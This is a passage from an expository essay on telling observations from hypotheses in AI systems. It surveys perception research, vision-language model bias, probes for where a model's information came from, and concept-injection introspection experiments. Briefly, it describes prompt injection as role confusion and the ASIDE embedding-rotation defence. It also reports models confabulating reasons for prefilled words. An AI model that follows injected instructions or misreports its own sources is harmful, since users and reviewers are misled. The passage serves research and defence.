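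Paul Churchland (1988) thought that Fodor was almost certainly wrong about the modules, and that even if Fodor was right, they would not give science a neutral foundation. A mechanism that beliefs cannot influence can still have assumptions built into it, as the illusion suggests. Fodor (1988) replied that nobody had claimed that modules guarantee true perceptions. He wanted to explain how observers with different theories can agree on what they see, and he argued that they can because their theories do not influence the mechanisms they see with.

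A reviewer needs this kind of agreement if two doctors are to compare their diagnoses with one X-ray film, but it does not protect them from an error they share. Votsis's *Perception and Observation Unladened* draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking for a partial remedy. Optical and electron microscopes rely on different theories but produce the same observation reports, so the reports probably do not depend on either theory. An ultrasound scan could support an X-ray in the same way.

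The illusion has also provided evidence against Fodor. *Diachronic Penetrability* (2013) cites long-standing findings that the illusion's strength varies between societies. This suggests that years of experience can change how people see, even though a newly acquired belief cannot. The same distinction applies to a neural network, which learns expectations during training and receives others in its prompt.

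Psychologists have reported hundreds of experiments in which beliefs, desires or intentions seem to alter perception. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception*, reviewed them and found none compelling. They argue that the experiments contain one or more of a handful of errors, such as mistaking a change in judgement for a change in what people see. In one experiment, people who held a wide rod estimated a gap to be narrower, supposedly because it looked harder to pass through. Firestone and Scholl had people make the estimate by adjusting a second gap until it matched the first. If the rod made gaps look narrower, it would affect both gaps equally and the error would cancel out. The error remained, so the rod had affected what people reported rather than what they saw.

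Their conclusion is still disputed. *Perception, As You Make It* (Vinson, Abney and colleagues, 2017) criticised it. The commentary's many signatories include Karl Friston, a neuroscientist known for the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input. But the argument about the rod applies to AI systems whoever is right about human vision. A wrong sentence about an image does not show where the error arose, because the system may have encoded the image correctly and then reported something else.

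Zenon Pylyshyn takes a middle position, claiming only that an early part of vision is unaffected by knowledge and expectations. *Is perception informationally encapsulated?* (2001) separates sensation, perception and observation, and its companion paper, *Reentrant neural pathways and the theory-ladenness of perception* (2001), argues that only the perceptual part of observation is free of theory. On this view, whether seeing is theory-laden depends on the stage.

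### How people tell what they saw from what they imagined

Memory raises a related difficulty, because people remember things they imagined as well as things they saw. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) proposed that memories usually have no label for their source, so people infer it from the memories' qualities. A memory of a real event tends to have more sensory detail and a clearer time and place, while a memory of something imagined may include traces of the effort of imagining it.

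The inference is usually good enough but can fail. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the examples of someone who cannot tell whether he took his medicine or only thought about taking it, and of a witness who must decide whether she saw the knife or heard about it later. A radiologist who vividly pictured an opacity while reading the referral note might later remember seeing one. Researchers have begun running similar tests on language models.

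Something similar happens during perception itself. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested this online. Each participant watched flickering visual noise while imagining stripes tilted to the left or right, and rated how vivid the imagined stripes were. On the tenth trial, without warning, the researchers faded real stripes into the noise until they were barely visible, then asked whether there had been stripes on the screen. They could ask each person only once, because people who know that real stripes may appear start looking for them.

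The analysis covered 272 people. When the imagined stripes tilted the same way as the real ones, 41% said the stripes were real, compared with 25% when the tilts differed. In the matching group, people who called the stripes real rated their imagery as more vivid, averaging 3.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.16 for those who thought they had only imagined the stripes.

If the brain kept imagery and perception apart, it should make no difference whether the tilts match. If it discounted whatever the person meant to imagine, matching stripes should seem less real. Dijkstra and Fleming's results fit a third model, in which the brain adds the two signals and compares the sum with a threshold:

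signal = imagery + input; "real" if the signal exceeds the threshold

With a threshold of 2.5, for example, imagery of strength 1.8 and faint stripes of strength 1.0 add up to 2.8 if their tilts match, and the stripes seem real. If the tilts differ, the signals do not add, and neither reaches the threshold alone. But a person with imagery of strength 2.8 and nothing on the screen would also report real stripes. In a second experiment with only noise on the last trial, about 12% of 339 people reported stripes, and their imagery was more vivid than that of the others.

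One weakness of the experiment is that Dijkstra and Fleming excluded 128 of their 400 participants, mostly because they could not reliably distinguish the faint patterns, and 36 because they reported the wrong tilt. The result also conflicts with a 1910 experiment in which Mary Cheves West Perky secretly projected faint pictures and her subjects thought they were imagining them. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that the threshold depends on what people expect. Hidden projectors were almost unheard of in 1910, so Perky's subjects had little reason to think the pictures were real. If they are right, even deciding that something is an observation depends partly on a hypothesis.

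*A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, a 2025 study led by Dijkstra, looked in the brain for the combined signal from imagery and perception. Barnett and colleagues, who later reused the data, list 24 participants with 384 trials each, in which people imagined and saw striped patterns in a brain scanner. Judgements of reality followed the combined strength of activity in the fusiform gyrus, a mid-level visual region, whether imagery or perception had produced it. Trial-to-trial fluctuations in this activity predicted when people would confuse imagery with perception. The region interacted with a network at the front of the brain that encoded the yes-or-no judgement of reality.

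Recordings from single brain cells complicate the picture. Simons Foundation's *Seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (2026) describes a study of 16 patients with electrodes in a part of the brain that represents visual objects. The researchers recorded nearly 1,000 neurons while the patients looked at 500 pictures and then imagined some of the objects. Nearly half of the neurons that had responded to the pictures became active again during imagery. Yet Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) point out in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* that a decoder, a program much like a probe, could tell seen objects from imagined ones using only a small number of neurons. They add that it is unclear what the decoder relies on. It may detect only that imagery is weaker, in which case it would make the same mistakes people do.

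Signal strength probably isn't the whole explanation. *Imagery*, a 2026 review, notes that people can vividly imagine impossible objects without taking them for real, and that they can often move a mental image just by willing it, which does not work with real things. Its definition of strength therefore includes plausibility and controllability as well as vividness.

A capable system can therefore use much the same code for what it receives and what it generates, and still usually tell them apart. It does so by inference, and it is most likely to mistake strong guesses for observations, as in the earlier example of two overlapping directions in a network. According to *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024), confidence would not expose these errors. An engineer who wants an AI system to do better could store the source of each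 item separately, which people apparently cannot do for themselves.

### The dog with five legs

Vision-language models make an error much like that of the people who glimpsed the red six of spades. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one countable detail in pictures of familiar things. They gave dogs a fifth leg and birds a third, added a stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and removed pieces from chessboards. They then asked GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

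On unaltered pictures, all five models answered every question correctly. On altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers would have been right for the usual object. One of the seven tasks raises the 17% average because it consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing scores 50%. Accuracy on the other six tasks averaged about 11%, and on counting animal legs it was 2%. People who see the animal pictures for two seconds count the legs almost perfectly.

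The expectation can come from the image itself as well as from training. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which every cell but one followed a simple pattern, and asked about the exception. No model could have memorised these grids, yet 43% of the answers fitted the surrounding pattern. Removing the background from the test images raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, presumably because the models had less to recognise.

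Telling the models not to assume anything from prior knowledge raised accuracy by only about two points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by about three. When asked each question five times, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer 93% of the time and reported an average confidence of 91%, but they were right only 18% of the time. A reviewer who relied on consistency or stated confidence would have accepted most of the errors.

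Expectation does not explain every mistake. In one variant, the researchers showed o4-mini labelled examples of normal and altered animals and warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%, because the model still usually miscounted the legs when it did not give the expected number. GPT-4.1 reached 61% accuracy with the same help.

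To find where the information gets lost, Vo and colleagues looked inside a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. A *vision encoder* turns the pixels into activations, a projection converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. The team trained linear probes at three points to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals, and images of four plain rectangles from images of five. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

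| Stage | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 95% | 99% |
| After projection | 91% | 98% |
| Last layer of the language model | 89% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 50% | 66% |

Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge, but their numbers may support a slightly different emphasis. Probe accuracy falls only about six points between the encoder and the last layer, while the model's answers are 39 points less accurate than a probe at the last layer. Most of the information is therefore still present when the model answers "four", as it did for 99% of the five-legged animals. This supports the case for readout from a shared representation, although someone would have to know to probe for legs.

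There are three reasons for caution. The model's answers were poor even for the rectangles, which have no usual number, so part of the gap comes from difficulty in turning what it encodes into a count. An image generator added the fifth legs, so the animal probes may have picked up traces of the editing as well as the legs. The rectangle images do not have that problem, because the team drew them with code. The result also comes from one small model, and a larger one may lose the information elsewhere.

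Models that had learned to mark objects before counting them did much better on the animals. Moondream-2B, a very small model of this kind, counted the legs correctly in 74% of the pictures. Each mark links part of the count to a place in the image, where a person can check it. Marking does not solve the problem in general, because Moondream-2B scored 17% on the logos and 0% on the patterned grids.

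Newer models have improved unevenly. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, averaged 31% in the same tests. It scored 85% on chess pieces, about twice as high as o4-mini, but only 5% on animal legs. *CounterCount* (2026) sets up the same conflict, this time between the usual number of ears or wheels and what a marked region of the picture shows. It still describes models as giving the expected answer when the image supports a different one, but the work it cites for this dates from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5's chess score makes it plausible that models have improved further since then, but its score on animal legs is a reason to test each new model before trusting its descriptions.

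### Observation relative to a stage

A weaker notion of observation survives these objections. An item can count as an observation *with respect to a particular hypothesis* if that hypothesis could not have affected it. This is close to what Fodor defended, since people who disagree about the hypothesis can still accept the item. It also turns a philosophical dispute into a question about how information flows through a system, which engineers can often answer.

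For the X-ray system, the answer changes from stage to stage:

| Stage | What may already have shaped it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Detector readings | Calibration, exposure and the decision to take this film | A scan with a different kind of instrument |
| Output of the vision encoder | What the encoder learned in training | A different encoder on the same film |
| Activations of the language model | Its training, the question and the referral note | A second run without the note |
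| "Opacity in the right lower lobe" | Everything above, and the choice of words | A reader who has only the film |

In models like LLaVA, the encoder processes the image before the language model combines it with the question. The referral note therefore cannot change the encoder's output. This makes the encoder a module in Fodor's sense, although it still carries expectations from training. Other models process images and text together from the start, and in those the film itself may be the last stage that the note could not have affected.

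A hospital can test whether a description was influenced by expectations from the prompt or from training. To test for the prompt's influence, it can run the same film with a note about fever and cough, with a note about a fall from a ladder, and with no note at all. If "opacity in the right lower lobe" appears every time, the notes did not produce it. This test is easier to run on software than on a radiologist, who cannot unread a note. Testing for expectations from training requires altered images, like the five-legged dogs. The hospital could, for example, flip a film so that the heart is on the unusual side and see whether the model still describes the usual anatomy.

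Both tests, and any rereading for a new hypothesis, need the original film. But the film has limits, because somebody ordered the chest X-ray on suspicion of a chest problem, and an archive holds only the scans that somebody thought to take.

In a typed record, an entry labelled "observation" should therefore link to the film and list what else the model had read before describing it. If the list includes a note saying "fever and cough", a reviewer knows to ask for a second description made without the note.

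## Whether language models encode where information came from

Running the model on a film with and without the referral note shows whether the note affected a description, but it takes an extra run for every input in doubt. Reading the source from the activations would be quicker, if language models encode it. Researchers have mostly studied two sources, the model's current input (its context) and what training has stored in its weights (its parametric knowledge). A reviewer also needs to know whether a statement from the context is an observation or a guess that a doctor wrote in the notes.

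### Making the two sources disagree

The usual experiment gives a model a statement that contradicts something it has learned. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) have a model complete "Paris is the capital of", and it answers "France". They then put the false statement "Paris is the capital of Italy" before the same words. The answer "Italy" now means the model used the context, "France" means it used parametric knowledge, and another answer, such as "Spain", matches neither source. They choose words for the false statement to which the model assigns very low probability, so the model is unlikely to have learned that statement in training.

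A false passage placed before a question often leads a language model to answer incorrectly. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on general-knowledge questions preceded by different passages. The table gives the share of correct answers for two of the models.

| Passage before the question | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 75% |
| Contains the right answer | 89% | 91% |
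| Contains a wrong answer | 36% | 41% |
| Unrelated to the question | 58% | 73% |

Even an unrelated passage lowered Llama's score by 13 points but Gemma's by only two. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a stronger result, in which six models given an irrelevant passage failed in over 60% of cases to use what they had learned. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the test.

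These experiments show which source a model relies on when the two conflict. In most real prompts the sources don't conflict, and a probe trained only on conflicting cases may learn to detect the conflict instead of the source.

### A probe for the source

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid contradictions by leaving the model only one source at a time. They take a Wikipedia passage and a name from it, and test in three ways whether the model can supply the name without the passage. If it can, they delete the name from the passage so that the model has to recall it; otherwise they leave the name in so that the model has to read it. They end each prompt with a cue such as "The [description] is called" and label it by whether they deleted the name.

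The researchers ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with about 25,000 prompts for each model. A linear probe on the first token of the answer reached an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). A probe on the last token of the name reached 0.94 to 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains some, but far from all, of the probe's success.

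Several other shortcuts could explain the rest. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as parametric when the team paired known facts with unrelated passages, so it probably wasn't responding merely to the presence of a relevant-looking passage. Part of the signal comes from repetition, when a name occurs in both the passage and the answer. When the team put the right answer into a passage where it had nothing to do with the question, the linear probe's score dropped to 0.72, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.54, close to guessing.

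When a model knew the answer and could also read it in the passage, the probe classified 87% of answers as coming from the context. This rules out the possibility that the probe only detects fame, which could be confused with source because models recall famous names and have to read obscure ones. The 87% is not a measure of accuracy, because no one can say which source the model used in those cases.

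The probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 on prompts that contradict the model's knowledge. This is better than the 0.64 to 0.76 scored by an earlier probe trained on contradictions, but clearly worse than the newer probe's score on prompts with one source. The lower score matters because a hospital would most want to know the source when the film and the textbook disagree.

Knowing the source of an answer also doesn't show whether the answer is correct. Errors were up to 70% more frequent when a question needed parametric knowledge but the probe indicated that the model had used an irrelevant passage, and about 30% more frequent when the question needed the passage but the probe indicated parametric knowledge. Many answers from the proper source were still wrong. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict correctness from activations. For Llama 3 8B, the best classifier was right 78% of the time,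 compared with 70% for always predicting "correct".

The probe assigns each answer a single dominant source, which suits questions about names better than medical questions. When a model writes "This patch suggests pneumonia", it gets the patch from the X-ray and what such patches usually mean from its training. A useful readout would have to separate these two sources within one sentence. Brink and colleagues also note that their method struggles when there is no clear name to examine.

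A related system already uses such a readout to label passages. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that a model's activations form two separable clusters, one for passages that agree with the model's knowledge and one for passages that conflict with it. A probe sorts incoming passages into these two groups, and the system puts markers around the conflicting ones before the model answers.

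### A switch between context and training

Brink and colleagues' probe shows that the source can be read, but because they did not intervene, it does not show whether the model uses it. The best evidence of use comes from a slightly older paper, *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, in which Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B to obey instructions such as "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context". Given the false statement that London is the capital of France, the model should answer "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second. They counted an example as correct only if the model got both right.

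They first found that the instruction takes effect in layers 12 to 16. Copying those layers' attention outputs from a run with one instruction into a run with the other was enough to switch the answer. The answer from the context became likely only after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to select the source before the later ones retrieve the answer.

They then looked for a single direction u at layer 16 that controls the choice. To test it, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the activations' component along u by hand:

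new activations = old activations without their component along u + c × u

Setting c = 6 should make the model follow the context, and c = −6 should make it follow its training. The model answered correctly in both settings for 83% of examples, compared with 95% when the instruction was in the prompt. The same direction worked for 73% of examples on the standard chat version of the model, which had no training on this task, and this was much better than that version did with written instructions. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each had a direction that worked similarly.

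Changing u, one direction among thousands, therefore determines which source the model draws on. But u encodes a setting, whereas the probe by Brink and colleagues is meant to detect something closer to a record of the sources used. An auditor who finds u set to "context" learns that the model was favouring its input, but not which statement came from which document. A model set to "context" can also still fill a gap from its training.

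Other parts of the network also affect the choice, though less. *Entropy neurons* change how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, while hardly changing how those words rank. Tighidet and colleagues suspected that these neurons suppress copying from the context. In Phi-1.5, a small model, they picked 12 entropy neurons in the last layer, fixed each at its average value and reran the contradictory prompts. They compared the results with those for 100 random sets of 12 other neurons.

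| Answer before the change | Moved to the context answer | Same, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither source | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Entropy neurons restrain copying from the context, since switching them off moved more answers towards the context than switching off random neurons did. But 99.5% of Phi-1.5's parametric answers did not change. The corresponding shift in Llama-3-8B was larger, at 6.2%. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, 7 to 9% of random neuron sets had an overall effect at least as large as that of the entropy neurons. Entropy neurons have only a minor influence on the choice of source, and an auditor would learn little about a given answer from reading them.

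There may be no fixed part of the network that shows which source a model's information came from. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) tested the components of a 26-layer Gemma model under three kinds of conflict between the prompt and parametric knowledge, which is stored in the model's weights. Only one MLP and six attention modules consistently favoured parametric knowledge in all three, and no complete layer did. The same component could favour either source, depending on what earlier layers had passed to it. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) describes one such dependence. When a text prompt contains relevant information about a name, early attention to that information suppresses the later MLPs that would otherwise add stored facts about the name.

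### From an answer back to the training data

If a probe correctly reports that an answer came from parametric knowledge, the item is distinguishable, but a reviewer still has nothing to check, because the source could be anywhere in trillions of words of training data. That data may also contain contradictions. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this *intra-memory conflict* and expects it for facts that are disputed or change over time. If a treatment guideline changed in 2020, a model may have learned both versions. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) looked for a single mechanism that settles such conflicts and concluded that there probably isn't one. Its results suggest that separate circuits retrieve the rival facts and that the stronger signal determines the answer.

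The most direct way to look for a source is to search the training data for the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute for AI's open models. The tool uses an index called a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. It can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions. According to Barez and colleagues, the tool starts at each word of the answer and finds the longest run of text from there that also occurs in the training data. It trims runs that break off inside a word and drops any that lie within a longer match.

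Their example is a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. The tool's matches include "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and, separately, the words that follow, "Eurovision Song Contest with the song". The tool found both halves of the sentence in the training data, but separate matches do not show that any single document connects them. Both halves could still have matched if the model had named the wrong contest.

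Exact matching also misses anything that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match, so longer snippets are split into short fragments that many files share. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored roughly 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source highly, although it did better at seven tokens.

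Even a perfect match shows only that the text was available to learn from. To show that the text caused the answer, one would have to retrain the model without it and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for each document would take far too much computation, so *influence methods* estimate the effect from a trained model. *TRAK* (2023), which presents one such method, defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. But its fact-tracing benchmark scores methods on whether they retrieve texts that express the same fact, so a method can score well without finding the examples that caused the model to state it.

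A document that states a fact may not have been necessary for the model to learn it. If a thousand documents state that Kenya is in Africa, for example, removing any one of them changes nothing. A document can also help the model learn a fact without stating it, as a travel article that mentions Nairobi, Mombasa and an African safari may have done. A doctor who wants to check a claim will find a document that states it more useful, but an engineer who wants to correct the model needs the documents that led the model to make the claim.

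In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced knowledge from the training data through the activations to the answer, again using the institute's open models. They counted how often each name occurs in the training data and wrote multiple-choice questions about frequent names and about names that occur exactly once. On questions about the rare names, a linear probe on the activations scored 84%, while the models answered 54% correctly. If the probe's score reflects real knowledge, a model may have learned a fact that it fails to state.

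They also compared questions about the training data with questions about events after the models' release. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, answered 80 to 83% of the first kind correctly and about 44% of the second. The team acknowledges that its choice of questions explains part of this gap, because it had removed every question about later events that any of the models could answer in an open-ended test. It also uses the path from data to answer to organise the analysis, without claiming to have shown that each stage causes the next. Models are more likely to answer correctly when the fact was in their training data, but this correlation doesn't link a particular answer to a particular document. Outsiders can't look for such a link in commercial models whose developers don't publish the training data.

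### How a model keeps track of who knows what

Tracing is easier within the context, because everything the model has read is still there. A system must distinguish what a person believes from what is true, since a referring doctor may not know what the film shows. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out in unusual detail how models do this in simple stories. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, but "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains, even though the story says it contains coffee.

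The team calls the mechanism a *lookback*. It resembles a cloakroom, where one half of a numbered ticket stays with the coat and its owner keeps the other. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, it works like this:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the model marks each character and each container as the first or second in the story.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the activations at the word "coffee" hold the marks of Carla and the cup, along with a mark for "second drink".
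3. When the question names Carla and the cup, copies of their marks reach the last token of the prompt. Attention finds the drink with matching marks and brings back "second drink".
4. From layer 34 to 52, the last token holds this mark but not the word "coffee". Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses the mark to fetch the word.

The evidence for the last step comes from an experiment with another story, in which Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The team copied the activations at the last token of that story into a run on the original story. Activations copied from a layer after 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Activations copied from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activations from these layers held only the mark "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was Bob's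 beer.

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model can use what Carla did to answer questions about Bob. It gets access to this through another lookback, between layers 24 and 31. Prakash and colleagues are less certain what information this step carries.

The mechanism offers a solution to the binding problem by linking each drink to a person and a container. The interventions show that the model relies on these links to track who knows about which drink, and a researcher can read the same information from them. The links are inside the network, and a typed record would have to store the same kind of link explicitly.

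These experiments do not yet show that a model could keep track of sources in a medical file. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly, so the results explain only its correct answers. The marks distinguish only first from second, and a file with 40 documents would need many more. They also show whose information something is, but not whether that person saw it or guessed it, so "Carla saw coffee" and "Carla guessed coffee" could have the same marks. Finally, the characters in these stories lack a fact, while a doctor may believe something false, although the team reports that the mechanism also appears in a separate set of stories called BigToM.

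### Labels for who is speaking

Chat systems label parts of their input by speaker, such as the user, a software tool or the model itself. These labels come close to typed records, since a tool's output is an observation and the model's own earlier messages may contain hypotheses. Usually the label is a marker before or around a passage, and the passage's words enter the network as the same numbers whoever is speaking, so the network has to carry the label forward to every word. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models' internal representation of who is speaking depends more on a text's style than on its label.

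*ASIDE* (2025) proposes to put the label into every word. An *embedding* is the list of numbers with which a token enters the network. Whoever runs the system marks each piece of text as instruction or data; an email service, for instance, would mark the emails as data. The network then rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees. If an embedding had only two numbers, a word that enters as (3, 1) in an instruction would enter as (−1, 3) in data. Multiplying the two versions number by number and adding up gives:

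3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0

The two versions of the word are therefore at right angles. Rotation does not change the length of each embedding or the angles between data words, so those with similar meanings stay close together.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with eight rotations between 22.5 and 180 degrees to find the best angle. The model's score for keeping instructions and data apart rose to 71.4% at 90 degrees and fell at larger angles. This fits the geometry, since a 180-degree rotation puts the data version of a word on the same line as the instruction version, pointing the opposite way. The comparison doesn't measure how much rotation improves on an ordinary model, and a score of 71.4% is still far from complete separation.

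The approach is appealing for separating observations from hypotheses because the system applies the rotation after reading the text, so no wording can undo it. But it distinguishes only two kinds of input. A laboratory result and a colleague's speculation would both enter as data, so someone would have to sort them first, as in Scientist AI. The rotation also fixes only how a word enters the network, and later layers can still mix it with the rest of the input.

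### What a probe proves

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that probes can produce positive findings even on an untrained network. A simple probe was given the activations of BERT, an older language model, with random weights, for 300 sentences from film reviews. It predicted better than chance whether a review was favourable. The network had learned nothing about films or opinions, so all of the learning happened in the probe. Words such as "terrible" and "wonderful" still enter a random network as different numbers and produce different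 activations, and the probe can learn which activations go with which verdict.

Researchers can correct for this by running the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights and counting only the difference in scores. If a probe for the source scored 0.92 on a trained model and 0.85 on its random copy, training would account for only 0.07. Partly trained copies, or copies with only some layers randomised, can show where the information comes from. Brink and colleagues used text-only classifiers as a similar control, but a random copy would be stricter because it would also reveal how much of the signal comes from the way the network passes words along.

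A probe that passes this test may still detect information that the model ignores or uses only briefly. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models which continent a country is in, and looked for the direction that distinguishes a question about Kenya from one about China. In Qwen-2.5-3B, the difference was readable in early layers, but changing it affected the answer only in later layers. They compared each change with random changes of the same size, since any large enough disturbance can alter an answer.

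In a further experiment, the prompt named two countries and asked about the first or the second. Changing the direction for "first or second" affected the answer in earlier layers but less in later ones, while changing the knowledge of the continent continued to affect it. The pattern varied, and Llama had no sustained range of layers in which changing the "first or second" direction worked. If source information behaves similarly, a late layer might still encode "from the film" quite accurately after the answer has stopped depending on it.

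Interventions can also mislead, because networks often have several routes to the same answer, and when a researcher blocks one, another may take over. Suppose a model could diagnose pneumonia from either the film or the referral note alone. Removing the film's direction from the activations would leave the diagnosis unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model never used the film. The paper on dead salmons argues that this redundancy is the deeper problem, because several incompatible explanations of one network can each pass a causal test. A researcher could reveal the redundancy in this example by blocking the two routes separately and then together, but only if they already suspected both.

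Finally, a direction that works in one setting may fail in another. The clearest evidence comes from directions that separate true statements from false ones. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) trained probes on single statements. The probes worked well on short conversations that ended in a lie, but very poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier.

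The reading along a direction can even reverse during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed prewritten conversations to a Gemma model, one about whether it was conscious and one about chakras, and tracked the reading along its direction for factual truth. The reading stayed roughly stable for general questions but flipped for questions on the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has experiences, so that answers to them that had registered as true later registered as false.

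The directions that encode a statement's source in a language model may be more robust than those that encode its truth, but most probes for source have been tested only on short prompts. A hospital that relied on such a probe would need to test it on consultations as long as its real ones, and on questions about the diagnosis under discussion.

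## Whether models can report where their information came from

A reviewer who cannot read a model's activations can still ask it where a statement came from, which takes one extra question and works with any commercial model. But an answer such as "I saw the opacity on Thursday's film" could be honest, or the model might write it simply because radiologists write such sentences. To find out whether the answer depends on anything inside the model, researchers need cases where they planted the item themselves and therefore know the right answer.

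### Planting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted concepts in several versions of Claude, the model made by his employer, Anthropic. The method, called *concept injection*, works like this:

1. He gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before the answer begins. He then subtracts the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The remainder is a *concept vector* for bread.
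2. In a new conversation, he tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials. He asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. From just before the question until the end of the answer, he adds the vector at the same layer:

   new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

4. On control trials, he asks the same question and adds nothing.

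An injected concept resembles a guess that has no source. For example, if "bread" is injected, the concept is active in the network, but no text mentions it. A model that can report its sources should be able to indicate that the concept did not come from the text.

A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the report before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model can learn about its own state by reading what it has just written. When researchers injected the concept "amphitheaters" at a late layer, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote the word in the middle of its denial, and then changed its answer.

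Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, it never reported a thought that wasn't there. A "yes" from such a model is therefore much more reliable than a "no". Suppose researchers inject a concept in 50 of 100 trials, and the model answers "yes" in 10 of those 50 and in none of the others. All ten "yes" answers are right, but 40 of the 90 "no" answers are wrong.

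When the model fails, its report can differ greatly from the state it describes. In one trial with the concept "ocean" injected, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high injection strengths, the model's answer became about the concept itself. With "dust" injected, it described a speck of dust as if it could see one.

Lindsey checked whether injection simply makes the model say "yes" more often. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer is "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers. He also gave the model another way to talk about the concept by inviting it to discuss anything it liked if it detected nothing. The detection rate stayed about the same, at 18%.

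The explanation in the prompt helped a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept, so a hospital can't rely on a model to report on its own that one of its ideas has no source.

### Text, thoughts and a word that someone else wrote

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to separating observation from hypothesis. He showed the model a sentence and injected an unrelated concept while the model processed it. He then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. A trial counted only if the model repeated the sentence exactly and named something that another model could match to the injected concept from a list of ten words. All the Claude models did much better than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

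The injected concept therefore did not overwrite the text, and the model could report either one on request. Lindsey does not find this very surprising, because different attention heads may fetch the literal words from early layers and the more abstract content from later ones, with the question determining which heads the model uses. The result was also fragile, since removing the instruction "Answer immediately" made the Opus models considerably worse. Each question also told the model which kind of item to report, but a model writing a medical summary has to sort the items without that help.

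A third experiment tested whether a model can tell its own words from someone else's. Developers can *prefill* a response by writing part of it for the model. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in a random answer such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Claude usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

He then repeated the test, but injected the concept "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the prefilled answer. Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer, did not have the same effect. The model's report therefore depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared.

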